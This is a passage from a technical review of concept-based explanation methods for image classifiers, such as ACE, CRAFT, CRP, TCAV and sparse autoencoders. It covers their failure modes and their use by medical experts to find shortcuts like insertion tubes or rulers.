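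Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When they removed the five most important concepts from the images, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly before. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the classes, the network still gave the right label more than 80% of the time, so its classifications of these classes depended little on how the parts were arranged.

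### Splitting an activation into concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow one part of an image to contain several concepts. Their program takes all the images that the network assigned to a class, including the wrong ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It cuts square patches from these images and records their activations in a table A, with one row per patch. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates A by the product of two smaller tables:

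$$A \approx UW, \qquad (U,W)=\arg\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A-UW\rVert^2$$

Each row of W represents a concept as an activation, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one patch contains. The program sets both tables to minimize the squared differences between A and UW.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the program finds the concepts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A patch with the activation (2, 2, 3) then contains one part of each:

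$$1\times(2,1,0)+1\times(0,1,3)=(2,2,3)$$

A patch with the activation (4, 3, 3) contains two parts of the first concept and one part of the second. If these concepts are "polyp" and "reflection", both patches contain both concepts, whereas k-means would put each patch in a single group.

The tables contain no negative numbers, so concepts can add to an activation but never cancel each other out. CRAFT thus assumes that each concept is a direction and each activation is a sum of these directions. The user must choose the number of concepts, and the solution is generally not unique.

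The choice of layer also matters, because a network tends to merge different concepts of the same class in layers closer to the output. If the examples of a concept look like a mixture, CRAFT can take the 10% of patches where the concept is strongest and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. This may split the concept into several clearer ones.

To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each entry in a patch's row of U by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and passes it through the rest of the network. After many repetitions, it calculates how much of the variation in the class score Y involves each concept. This share is called the total Sobol index:

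$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

M~i stands for the random numbers of all concepts except i, so the numerator is the average variation in Y when only concept i changes. If Y equals 4m₁ + 2m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers of two concepts, the concepts contribute variation in the ratio 16 to 4, so their indices are 0.8 and 0.2.

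Fel and colleagues found that removing the top-ranked concepts lowered the class score faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. However, the Sobol index has no sign, so an insertion tube that lowers the score for "abnormal" would look as important as a lesion that raises it by the same amount, although their TCAV scores would differ.

The expert sees the patches that contain the most of each concept, how important that concept is for the class and, for any image, a separate heatmap for each concept. One network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traced this mistake to two concepts that the researchers called "dirt" and "ski pants"; ski pants are typical of people shovelling snow.

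### What people made of the concepts

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT by forward simulation, in which people use explanations to predict a network's output. Online participants studied images with the network's predictions and one type of explanation, then predicted its output for new images. The table gives the percentage they predicted correctly, averaged over three sessions. The heatmap row gives the result for the best of six heatmap methods on each task.

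| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Best heatmap | 82.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, global concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, global concepts and local heatmaps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

CRAFT clearly helped participants in the husky task, where the network had a bias they could discover. Most of its lead over ordinary heatmaps came from adding local explanations, since global concepts alone were only about two percentage points better than the best heatmap. That lead nearly disappeared in the leaf task, which is the closest of the three to expert work. The leaves came from a collection used to study fossil plants, and untrained people find them hard to tell apart. In the fox task, where participants had to understand complicated errors, all the concept explanations did worse than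 no explanation.

In a separate experiment, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 lay people looked at five patches and tried to find the one that belonged to a different concept of the same class. The experts succeeded 70% of the time and the lay people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. After CRAFT split the concepts at an earlier layer, these figures rose to 75% and 67%, although the gain for the experts could be due to chance.

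When Ghorbani tested ACE, 30 participants found the odd one out of six images 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) used a harder task to test ACE, MCD and their own method, HU-MCD, which builds on MCD. 41 online participants saw a highlighted region in an image and chose which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. They were right 43% of the time with ACE, 70% with HU-MCD and 31% with MCD. The segments within an ACE group may look alike, as the earlier test showed, but that is of limited use if people can't tell the groups apart.

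Much of HU-MCD's improvement comes from better segments. It cuts up images with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines that people had drawn or checked, and keeps the colour around a segment from affecting the activation. It also lets a concept occupy several directions in a layer, on the assumption that a single direction may be too narrow. The contributions of all the concepts, plus a remainder that belongs to none of them, add up exactly to the class score. An expert can therefore see how much of the score the concepts leave unexplained, which is not possible with ACE or CRAFT. This calculation currently works only if the network is linear after the chosen layer.

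Even with HU-MCD, participants marked only 67% of the concepts as recognisable. The images came from ten everyday classes, such as zebras and police vans. The method may work less well on microscope images of tissue, because the Segment Anything Model has learned to outline objects, while pathologists often look for textures without clear edges.

### Following a single channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) does not search for directions, since it takes each channel to be a concept. To calculate how much a channel contributed to a prediction, the program by Achtibat and colleagues starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron j divides its share, called its relevance R, among the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to what each supplied:

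$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here z_ij is the amount neuron i supplied and z_j is the total. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received 3 units from a "fur" channel and 1 unit from an "eye" channel, "fur" gets 1.5 and "eye" gets 0.5. To find where in the image a channel mattered, the program sets the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero and continues back to the pixels.

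The expert sees the most relevant channels, each with a score, a heatmap and a set of example images. Achtibat and colleagues choose examples in which the channel had high relevance for the class, because a strongly active channel may contribute nothing to the prediction or even count against it. In one network, the channels for round buttons responded to both laptops and remote controls, but they raised the score for "remote control" and lowered it for "laptop".

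Assuming one concept per channel is convenient but often wrong. One channel responded to thin white lines, which the network used to recognise watermarks on photographs of safes, whistles and mops, as well as a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. An expert who saw only the safes would probably call the channel "watermark". Several channels can also share a concept, as the button channels did.

To test CRP with people, Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. Lay participants, 25 for each type of explanation, judged whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, they recognised its influence in 89% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73%, compared with 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM. But participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. The researchers had told participants about the border in advance,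 so the study does not show whether people would have discovered it themselves.

CRP explains one prediction at a time. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, turn its results into a global explanation called PCX. For every training image of a class, a program lists the relevance of all channels in one layer. It then fits a set of clusters to these lists:

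$$p_k(\nu)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

In this formula, ν is an image's list of relevances, and each cluster has a centre μ, a spread Σ and a share λ of the images. The centre is a prototype, a typical combination of concepts that leads the network to the class. The expert sees the training image closest to each centre, along with its most relevant concepts. For "abnormal" endoscopy images, one prototype might represent polyps and another ulcerative colitis, whereas a single average would combine the two.

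An expert can also compare a new prediction with the nearest prototype. Suppose the polyp prototype has a relevance of 0.5 for "polyp", 0.3 for "redness" and 0 for "instrument", while a patient's image has 0.45, 0.05 and 0.3. The network relied less than usual on redness (−0.25) and more on the instrument (+0.3), so the doctor has reason to examine this prediction closely.

For ImageNet, the prototypes exposed faults in the training data. Some consisted of wrongly labelled images, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in the class "passenger car". Others showed likely shortcuts, including tennis balls next to dogs and fences in front of lynxes. The user again chooses the number of clusters, and a rare combination of concepts may not get its own prototype.

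### Sparse autoencoders

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, note that single neurons frequently respond to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few features that are active. According to *PSF-Med* (2026), the list is much longer than the activation itself. A common form of the training loss is:

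$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert a-\sum_j f_j(a)\,d_j\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |f_j(a)|$$

Each feature j has a direction d_j and a value f_j for the activation a. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features or large feature values. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

If every direction has length 1, the features for "polyp" and "reflection" need values of about 2.24 and 3.16 to rebuild the activation (2, 2, 3) from the CRAFT example. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.54. One feature for each of the three neurons could also rebuild the activation perfectly, with values of 2, 2 and 3, but the penalty would be 0.70. Training therefore favours the two features that correspond to concepts.

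Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that a layer represents many more concepts than it has neurons, but that only a few are present in any one input. *PSF-Med* applies a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features to MedGemma, a medical model for text and images. About 77 of these features are active for each token, a small piece of the input.

The loss used to find features doesn't include class labels, so a feature can be easy to recognise but irrelevant to a diagnosis. Researchers have to calculate its importance separately, for example by switching it off and measuring the change in the output. The expert typically sees the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, sometimes with a written description.

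Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to several medical foundation models. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) uses them to generate radiology reports, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) examines a model that processes both text and images. In pathology, *EXPOSE* (2026) applies them to foundation models, and *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) concerns prostate cancer grading.

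Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of a foundation model's performance on later tasks. An expert could reasonably inspect ten features, but not 16,000. However, a language model wrote the feature descriptions, and the performance figure doesn't show how many features a radiologist could name or whether she would agree with the descriptions. We still don't know how many features experts can name in such models.

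Feature names may also stop applying when developers retrain the autoencoder. The Gleason paper cites *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). A pathologist who has named hundreds of features might have to start again after retraining.

### Letting experts steer the search

An automatic search may miss a concept that an expert cares about or mix it with something else. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets the user correct the search. Its tool, ConceptExtract, places similar image patches close together on a map. The user marks some patches as examples of a concept, such as "shadow", and others as counterexamples. A small network learns from these marks and scores every other patch from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain the concept.

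The user then corrects the most informative patches, especially those that the small network confidently but wrongly assigned to the concept, and trains it again. Zhao and colleagues report that this takes fewer labels than choosing patches at random. The tool can show how the concept affects a model's predictions, for example whether tree shadows on the road cause the model to detect dogs that aren't there. They designed ConceptExtract for model developers, but a pathologist could label patches in the same way.

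Huang and colleagues designed ConceptExplainer for people without machine-learning expertise. It runs ACE on many classes, removes groups whose TCAV scores are not significant and sorts the rest into families of similar concepts. Users can browse these families, add notes and change the search settings. They can also see which concepts two classes share. White wolves and Samoyed dogs share "white fur", which may explain why a network confuses them. Users start from concepts the program has found, whereas in ConceptExtract they can define a concept themselves.

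DictXAI, a method by Schnake and colleagues, defines concepts in the input rather than in the network's layers, using a dictionary of patterns whose meaning is known or at least visible. It rebuilds each input as a sum of a few patterns, adds the remainder so that the prediction stays the same, and divides the prediction among the patterns. The result has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's, but the patterns are pieces of an image or signal that an expert can look at directly.

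Researchers tested DictXAI on a network that classifies the QRS complex, the sharp spike in an electrocardiogram, as narrow or wide. A wide complex can be a sign of heart disease. The network was 95% accurate. An ordinary heatmap only marked the spikes. DictXAI, using a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms of known width and position, indicated that the network mainly detected wide complexes and output "narrow" when it detected none. If so, noise that hides a wide complex should push the output towards "narrow". Moderate amounts of added noise had this effect, but extreme amounts reversed it. A noisy recording from a wearable device could therefore make a patient with a wide complex appear healthy.

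In another example, the dictionary consisted of 1,104 mass spectra from 23 cultures of known microbes, so the explanation of why two mixtures looked similar was a list of microbes instead of a set of peaks. Schnake and colleagues also removed watermarks from images of handwritten digits by deleting the matching patterns. After retraining, accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy achieved by training on clean images. But a program given the watermark's location selected the patterns to delete, so the experiment doesn't show that a person could have picked them out.

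Heartbeats and spectra suit this method because specialists already describe them as sums of known parts. A polyp, however, can appear anywhere in an image, at any size and from any angle, so a dictionary would need a huge number of patterns. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that this number can grow exponentially with input size. If experts compile the dictionary, a microbe they leave out also can't appear in the explanation, which is the kind of limitation concept discovery was supposed to remove. A dictionary learned from data can contain unexpected patterns, but someone then has to interpret them.

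### When the viewer supplies the name

Ghorbani and colleagues asked participants to describe each ACE concept in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference affects predictions of the network's behavior, because a concept that responds to faces will not respond to a person seen from behind. Achtibat and colleagues also admit that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" are based on their own "subjective understanding" of the examples.

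Medical training helps experts name concepts more precisely, but it may also lead them to see a familiar sign where the network responds to something simpler. Suppose all twelve image patches for an important concept show a red polyp. An endoscopist names the concept "polyp", although the network may be responding only to the colour. She can check by measuring whether images of pale polyps and of red tissue without polyps activate the concept. If every polyp in the hospital's collection is red, she will need images from elsewhere.

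## When is a global concept explanation wrong?

A global concept explanation is wrong when it misstates how a concept affects the network's output. In TCAV, errors can arise when someone collects the example images, picks a layer, fits the CAV or interprets the score. The significance test misses many of them because it only checks whether the scores stay consistent when the random comparison images change, and a systematic error can also produce consistent scores.

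### The images that define a concept

The probe dataset is the set of examples that define or label concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same network twice to see how much the choice of probe dataset matters. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They took the concept labels first from ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and then from Pascal (10,103 photographs).

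One method predicted the network's output from the concepts that people had marked in each photograph. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink when the photographs came from the ADE20k collection, but were plaything and road when they came from Pascal. Another method, NetDissect, labels each neuron with a concept that strongly activates it. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two collections, including one that changed from "pool table" to "horse".

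The researchers also fitted CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both collections. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees.

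Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. A hospital can take one from its own archive, but someone then has to label the concepts in its images.

A CAV's accuracy also depends on the comparison images. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs with 70 images per concept. The CAVs for clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate with random comparison images, but 60% to 75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as free of the concept. The choice of comparison images also changes what a CAV means. If they contain no streaks at all, a CAV for irregular streaks may represent streaks in general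 and reveal little about irregularity.

CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80% to 90%. A dermatologist could therefore test this network for these possible shortcuts with more confidence than for the signs she uses herself.

### Which concepts, and how many

Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" assumes that the network recognises bathtubs and infers the room from them, which would be odd if bathtubs were harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy's team measured this with normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above the others and can be compared between rare and common concepts. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9% and "bathtub" 11.1%. The median was 37.5% for the scenes and 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the larger collection that contains both ADE20k and Pascal. For photographs of birds, the median was 65.9%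 for species and 2.3% for concepts.

The researchers conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. The comparison favours the classes, however, because developers trained a whole network to recognise them, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on existing activations. A network could also make some use of a concept, such as a bathtub, that it detects unreliably. A low score is therefore a good reason to doubt an explanation, but doesn't prove it wrong.

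An explanation can also contain too many concepts for the reader to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and gave each person ten photographs with one type of explanation. If the explanation used concepts, participants marked each one as present or absent, and a program used these marks to calculate which of four scenes the explanation favoured.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Network's output predicted correctly |
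|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per scene | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants also chose how many concepts they would prefer, after seeing how much more of the network's behaviour the longer explanations captured. Eight, 16 and 32 concepts together received 82% of the choices, while 64 received 6%. The researchers therefore propose an upper limit of 32.

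This limit is mostly a matter of preference. Nobody performed the task with 64 concepts. The accuracy of the predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32, but recognition had already dropped at 16. Endoscopists would probably recognise medical concepts more reliably than these participants recognised household objects, but the 62 concepts in the polyp model by Ji and colleagues would still take a long time to check one by one.

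### The choice of layer

A CAV belongs to one layer, and a CAV for the same concept in another layer may affect the output differently. For example, if a step between two layers replaces negative values with zero, adding 2 to an entry of 1 raises the result from 1 to 3, but adding 2 to an entry of −3 leaves it at 0. No single vector in the later layer can reproduce both effects. Nicolson's team proved that two CAVs can match for every input only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly plus a part that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV. Deep networks are very unlikely to meet this condition.

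TCAV scores for the same concept can contradict each other across layers. In a network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" raised the score for one class in one layer and lowered it in the next, although the CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer. In a network trained on ImageNet, "striped" raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones.

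To measure how common this is, the researchers gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score. The score is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers, 0.5 if the layers split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of the pairs, respectively, scored 0.5 or less. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. An expert should also choose the layers before seeing the scores, because choosing them afterwards often makes it possible to select the result.

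### A direction that separates but does not represent

*Navigating Neural Space* shows how unrelated signals can make the usual CAV, which comes from a classifier, point in the wrong direction. Suppose one neuron responds to polyps and to the brightness of the lamp, and another responds only to brightness. For an image with brightness n, the activation is (1 + n, n) if there is a polyp and (n, n) if there isn't. The classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by subtracting the second neuron from the first, which cancels the brightness and gives a CAV of (0.71, −0.71). But adding a polyp changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is (1, 0).

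If the gradient of the "abnormal" score is (0.2, 0.5) for every image, the derivative is 0.2 along the true direction and −0.21 along the CAV. The TCAV score is then 0 when it should be 1.

The proposed correction, a pattern-based CAV, asks how the activations change with the concept label t, which is +1 or −1:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)} \;\propto\; \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}$$

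For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, up to a scaling factor. If brightness has the same average in both groups, it cancels out and the difference gives the correct direction.

The researchers tested this on images in which they controlled the concept, such as skin photographs with an inserted timestamp. They found the true direction by comparing an image's activations with and without the timestamp. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than classifier-based CAVs in all 13 layers tested, for all three datasets. The researchers also drew artificial birds in which one body part defined each class, so an accurate network had to use that part. Pattern-based CAVs gave the most extreme TCAV scores possible for all three networks tested, while classifier-based CAVs did so for only one.

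The correction doesn't help when the groups also differ in something else on average. If the polyp images are also brighter by 0.5, the pattern-based direction becomes (1.5, 0.5). Classifiers are still better at deciding whether an image contains a concept.

### Overlapping concepts

Even an accurate direction can mislead if it overlaps with that of another concept. Take a network that uses only concept B. Its gradient always points along B's CAV, with a positive strength c that varies between images. If the CAVs of A and B have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, the derivative along A is

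$$S_A(x) = c(x)\, v_B\cdot v_A = 0.6\,c(x) > 0$$

Every derivative along A is positive, so the unused concept A gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as B. A dot product of 0.01 would give the same score in this idealised network because the score does not depend on the size of the derivatives.

Nicolson and colleagues produced the effect with their artificial images. Colours and shapes were independent in one dataset, but only triangles could be red in another. The network trained on each dataset learned the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. Only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high in several layers of the first network, but "red" also scored high in the second. The second network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, whatever their colour, so the researchers think it unlikely that the network used red. Red could still have raised the class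 score without changing any classifications.

Their remedy starts with a table of the cosine similarities between all the CAVs, which an expert can compare with what she knows about the concepts. For example, the CAVs for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should point in roughly opposite directions. If two CAVs point in similar directions, a high score for one may reflect either concept.

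A further calculation can sometimes separate them. Let B's CAV be (1, 0) and A's (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the part that A shares with B leaves (0, 0.8), and the derivative along this remainder is zero. Subtracting the part that B shares with A leaves (0.64, −0.48), and the derivative is still 0.64c, so only B has an effect of its own. But when red and triangle always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Subtraction then leaves almost nothing, and the expert needs images that show one concept without the other.

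### Position in the image

In a layer with 8 × 8 positions, a CAV has separate entries for each position. If every example polyp is on the left, the entries for the right may be close to zero. The gradient on the right then has little effect on the TCAV score, so the score reflects "polyp on the left" even though the concept is labelled "polyp".

Nicolson's check is to calculate the length of the CAV at each position (i, j) across all channels d:

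$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_d v_{ijd}^2}$$

An even map is reassuring for a concept that can appear anywhere, but for "dark corners" we would expect high values at the edges. If the map is uneven without good reason, the expert can add examples from other positions.

One can also use this effect to test whether a network's response to a concept depends on where the concept appears. For a network that recognised striped triangles only on the left, "stripes on the left" scored high, while the score for "stripes on the right" was often no different from random. The same test could show whether an endoscopy network responds to polyps the same way wherever they appear.

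### Variation between repeated CAVs

Refitting a CAV with different random comparison images gives a different direction. *Navigating Neural Space* reports that classifier-based CAVs also depend on the random seed and on a setting that limits the size of the weights, especially when there are few examples. This variation may have caused some of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal.

Averaging TCAV scores over many runs can hide disagreement between them. In the layer just before a typical network's output, each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. If 21 of 30 runs give 1, the mean is 0.7 because the CAV pointed the other way in nine runs, but a doctor would read it as an effect in 70% of the images. Reporting the individual scores or their standard deviation, here about 0.46, would prevent this misunderstanding.

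Repeated runs usually keep the same concept examples, so if all 30 photographs of polyps are red, 500 runs can agree even if the score reflects redness rather than polyps. Drawing new subsets of the concept examples shows how much the score depends on particular pictures, but it does not reveal a fault that all the pictures share.

### Association mistaken for cause

TCAV changes the activation, but it takes the direction of the change from images in which a concept occurs together with other things. Other methods only measure how often a concept and an output coincide. Suppose a network gives "abnormal" an average probability of 0.15 for images with an insertion tube and 0.60 for images without one. The 0.45 gap could arise because tubes appear mostly in images of healthy tissue.

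To measure the effect of the tube itself, someone has to change the tube and leave the rest alone. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues called the resulting difference the causal concept effect:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat y \mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat y \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here ŷ is the network's output, and do(C = 1) means adding the concept to every image rather than selecting images that already contain it. If the average output is 0.38 with a tube added to every image and 0.46 with every tube removed, the effect is −0.08, so most of the 0.45 gap had another cause.

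A tube is easy to paste into an image, but inflammation is not, and inflamed tissue should also turn redder. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, therefore combine the network with two other components. A causal model describes how the concepts influence each other, and a generator turns a changed list of concepts into a changed image. Their main measure is the probability of sufficiency:

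$$P\big(\hat y_{do(C=1)}=1 \mid C=0,\ \hat y=0\big)$$

This is the probability that adding the concept would produce the label in cases that have neither. If a program adds a polyp to 500 polyp-free images that the network labelled normal, and the network then labels 425 of them abnormal, the estimate is 0.85. Unlike a TCAV score, it measures how often a complete change in the concept changes the label.

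In a demonstration of the method on photographs of celebrities, adding glasses didn't change the label for two people whom the network had labelled young, but adding grey hair changed it for one of them. Making a person older in the causal model also made grey hair and glasses more likely, so the generator could alter several features at once.

The result depends on assumptions that are hard to verify. The concepts have to cover enough of what the network uses, and the generator must change nothing else. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of data can fully determine the causal model. In their demonstration, they used a language model to determine which concepts cause which. Doctors could do this with more authority for diseases and their signs. If doctors can't specify the whole causal model, the framework may still give a range of possible values.

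### Building the concepts into the network

All these methods explain an existing network from outside. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) instead builds a network whose class score is a sum of concept contributions. The network contains a sparse autoencoder, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction of the activation. The score therefore can't depend on information the autoencoder left out, as it could if someone added the autoencoder afterwards.

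The other ingredient is a type of layer called B-cos. Each neuron multiplies its input x by a weight vector w of length 1 and then scales the result by how well the two align:

$$\text{output} = (w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x,w)\rvert^{B-1}$$

With w = (1, 0), x = (3, 4) and B = 2, the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. For this input, the neuron behaves like a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0). A chain of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum for each input, which gives the exact contribution of every concept. In one example, "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

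An expert cannot tell from exact contributions what would happen without the concept. In the calculation above, the second entry contributes 0 × 4 = 0, but setting it to 0 changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. An insertion tube with no contribution could likewise suppress the score for "abnormal". Someone would have to remove the tube and run the network again to find out whether it does.

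Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report competitive accuracy on ImageNet and concepts that users found easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. Their approach removes the need to estimate each concept's contribution, but people still have to name the concepts, and a hospital can't apply it to an ordinary network it already uses.

### Auditing an explanation

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests an existing explanation. It divides an image into small regions, hides different combinations of them and records how much the response for each concept changes. A second, simpler model then learns to predict these changes from the hidden regions, giving more weight to images that remain close to the original.

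The audit reports five properties:

- attribution accuracy, or whether the regions that matter most are medically relevant
- fidelity, or how well the simpler model predicts the changes
- faithfulness, measured as the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence is missing and how much the concept's response changes
- stability, or how similar the explanation remains after someone adds a date or logo to the image
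- consistency, or how little the results vary when the program analyses the same image again

The researchers measure stability by dividing the number of elements that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. If one explanation marks regions 1 to 4 and the other marks regions 2 to 5, stability is 3/5.

The audit covered lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. One set of concept responses came from MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, and the other from a vision-language model. MedSAM located the concepts better, and the simpler model explained 85% of the variation in its responses. The vision-language model was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some of the added marks.

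Neither system was diagnosing a disease, so the audit cannot show whether lesions influence a classifier's diagnosis. It can show that the response for "lesion" depends on a date stamp, which would be a serious fault. Mollapour and colleagues therefore examine how concepts are detected, but not their effect on the output, which a TCAV score is meant to describe.

### Does agreement between methods help?

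*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) treats agreement between several explanation methods as necessary but not sufficient for an expert to trust their explanations. Each method must first give similar explanations for similar networks and different explanations for different ones. Then different methods with the same goal should agree about the same network, and should not agree in the same way about a different one. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often explanations that meet these criteria are correct.

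How much agreement is worth depends on whether the methods make the same mistakes. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a network uses insertion tubes. Each of two methods reports a tube effect in 80% of the networks that have one and in 20% of those that don't. If their errors are independent and both report an effect, the probability rises to 87%:

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8^2}{0.3\times0.8^2+0.7\times0.2^2}\approx 0.87$$

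If both methods always err together, the second adds no evidence and the probability is only 63%. Two methods that use the same CAV come close to this, because they share the faults that come from its probe images, its layer and its overlap with other concepts. Agreement between TCAV and an experiment that edits the images is much better evidence.

Requiring methods to agree can also count against a correct one. In the test by Schrouff and colleagues, TCAV and ICS disagreed about the bars' colour, which was irrelevant, and this was a reason to doubt only TCAV. Methods may also disagree because they measure different things, for example if one measures whether a network represents a concept and the other measures whether the network uses it. When TCAV and CRP disagreed about instruments in the endoscopy network, pasting tubes into the images was more informative than a third explanation would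 have been.

Agreement between the methods is more informative when developers also test them on a control network. This second network can be trained on images in which tubes are equally common in both classes, so that tubes are of little use for telling the classes apart. If the methods show the same tube effect for this network, the effect probably comes from the methods or their example images.

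## Can experts find and repair a network's faults through its concepts?

An endoscopist may discover that a network relies on insertion tubes, but the network will keep making the same mistakes until someone changes it. Finding such a fault requires a person to notice the cue and recognise that it has no medical meaning. To repair the fault, developers then have to stop the network from using the cue without making it worse at recognising disease. A method can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, so each needs its own test.

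### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help auditors find a shortcut they don't already know about. They added chosen artefacts to images, trained networks that verifiably relied on them, and measured how well three kinds of explanation exposed the artefacts: heatmaps, concept activation methods and rankings of the training images behind a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user did not know the artefact in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also point to a shortcut in a network that had none, which might lead a hospital to try to repair a sound network.

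The result is unsurprising for TCAV, because people would collect pictures with blurred backgrounds only if they already suspected blur. Even with a discovery method such as ACE, someone has to look at a group of blurry patches and recognize that they have blur in common, rather than grass or brick.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this study and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Even with a good score, a hospital usually has only the network it bought, so it can't compare that network's explanations with those of a sound one, as researchers can.

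### Searching for unusual behaviour

Pahde and colleagues had more success on medical data, with methods that look for unusual behaviour instead of testing a chosen concept. A program uses the same kind of channel relevances as PCX to map images of one class, placing those with similar values close together. A person then inspects the groups that stand apart. The program can also map the channels, placing those the network uses in similar ways close together.

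The researchers applied these maps, along with PCX prototypes, to networks for skin lesions, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. Some of the shortcuts occurred naturally, such as rulers next to melanomas, band-aids next to harmless moles and pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The researchers inserted others into a single class in each collection. They report that they detected every shortcut they considered, but the choice of method mattered:

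- Rulers formed a group when the program compared the relevance of channels, but not when it compared ordinary heatmaps, because rulers appear in different places.
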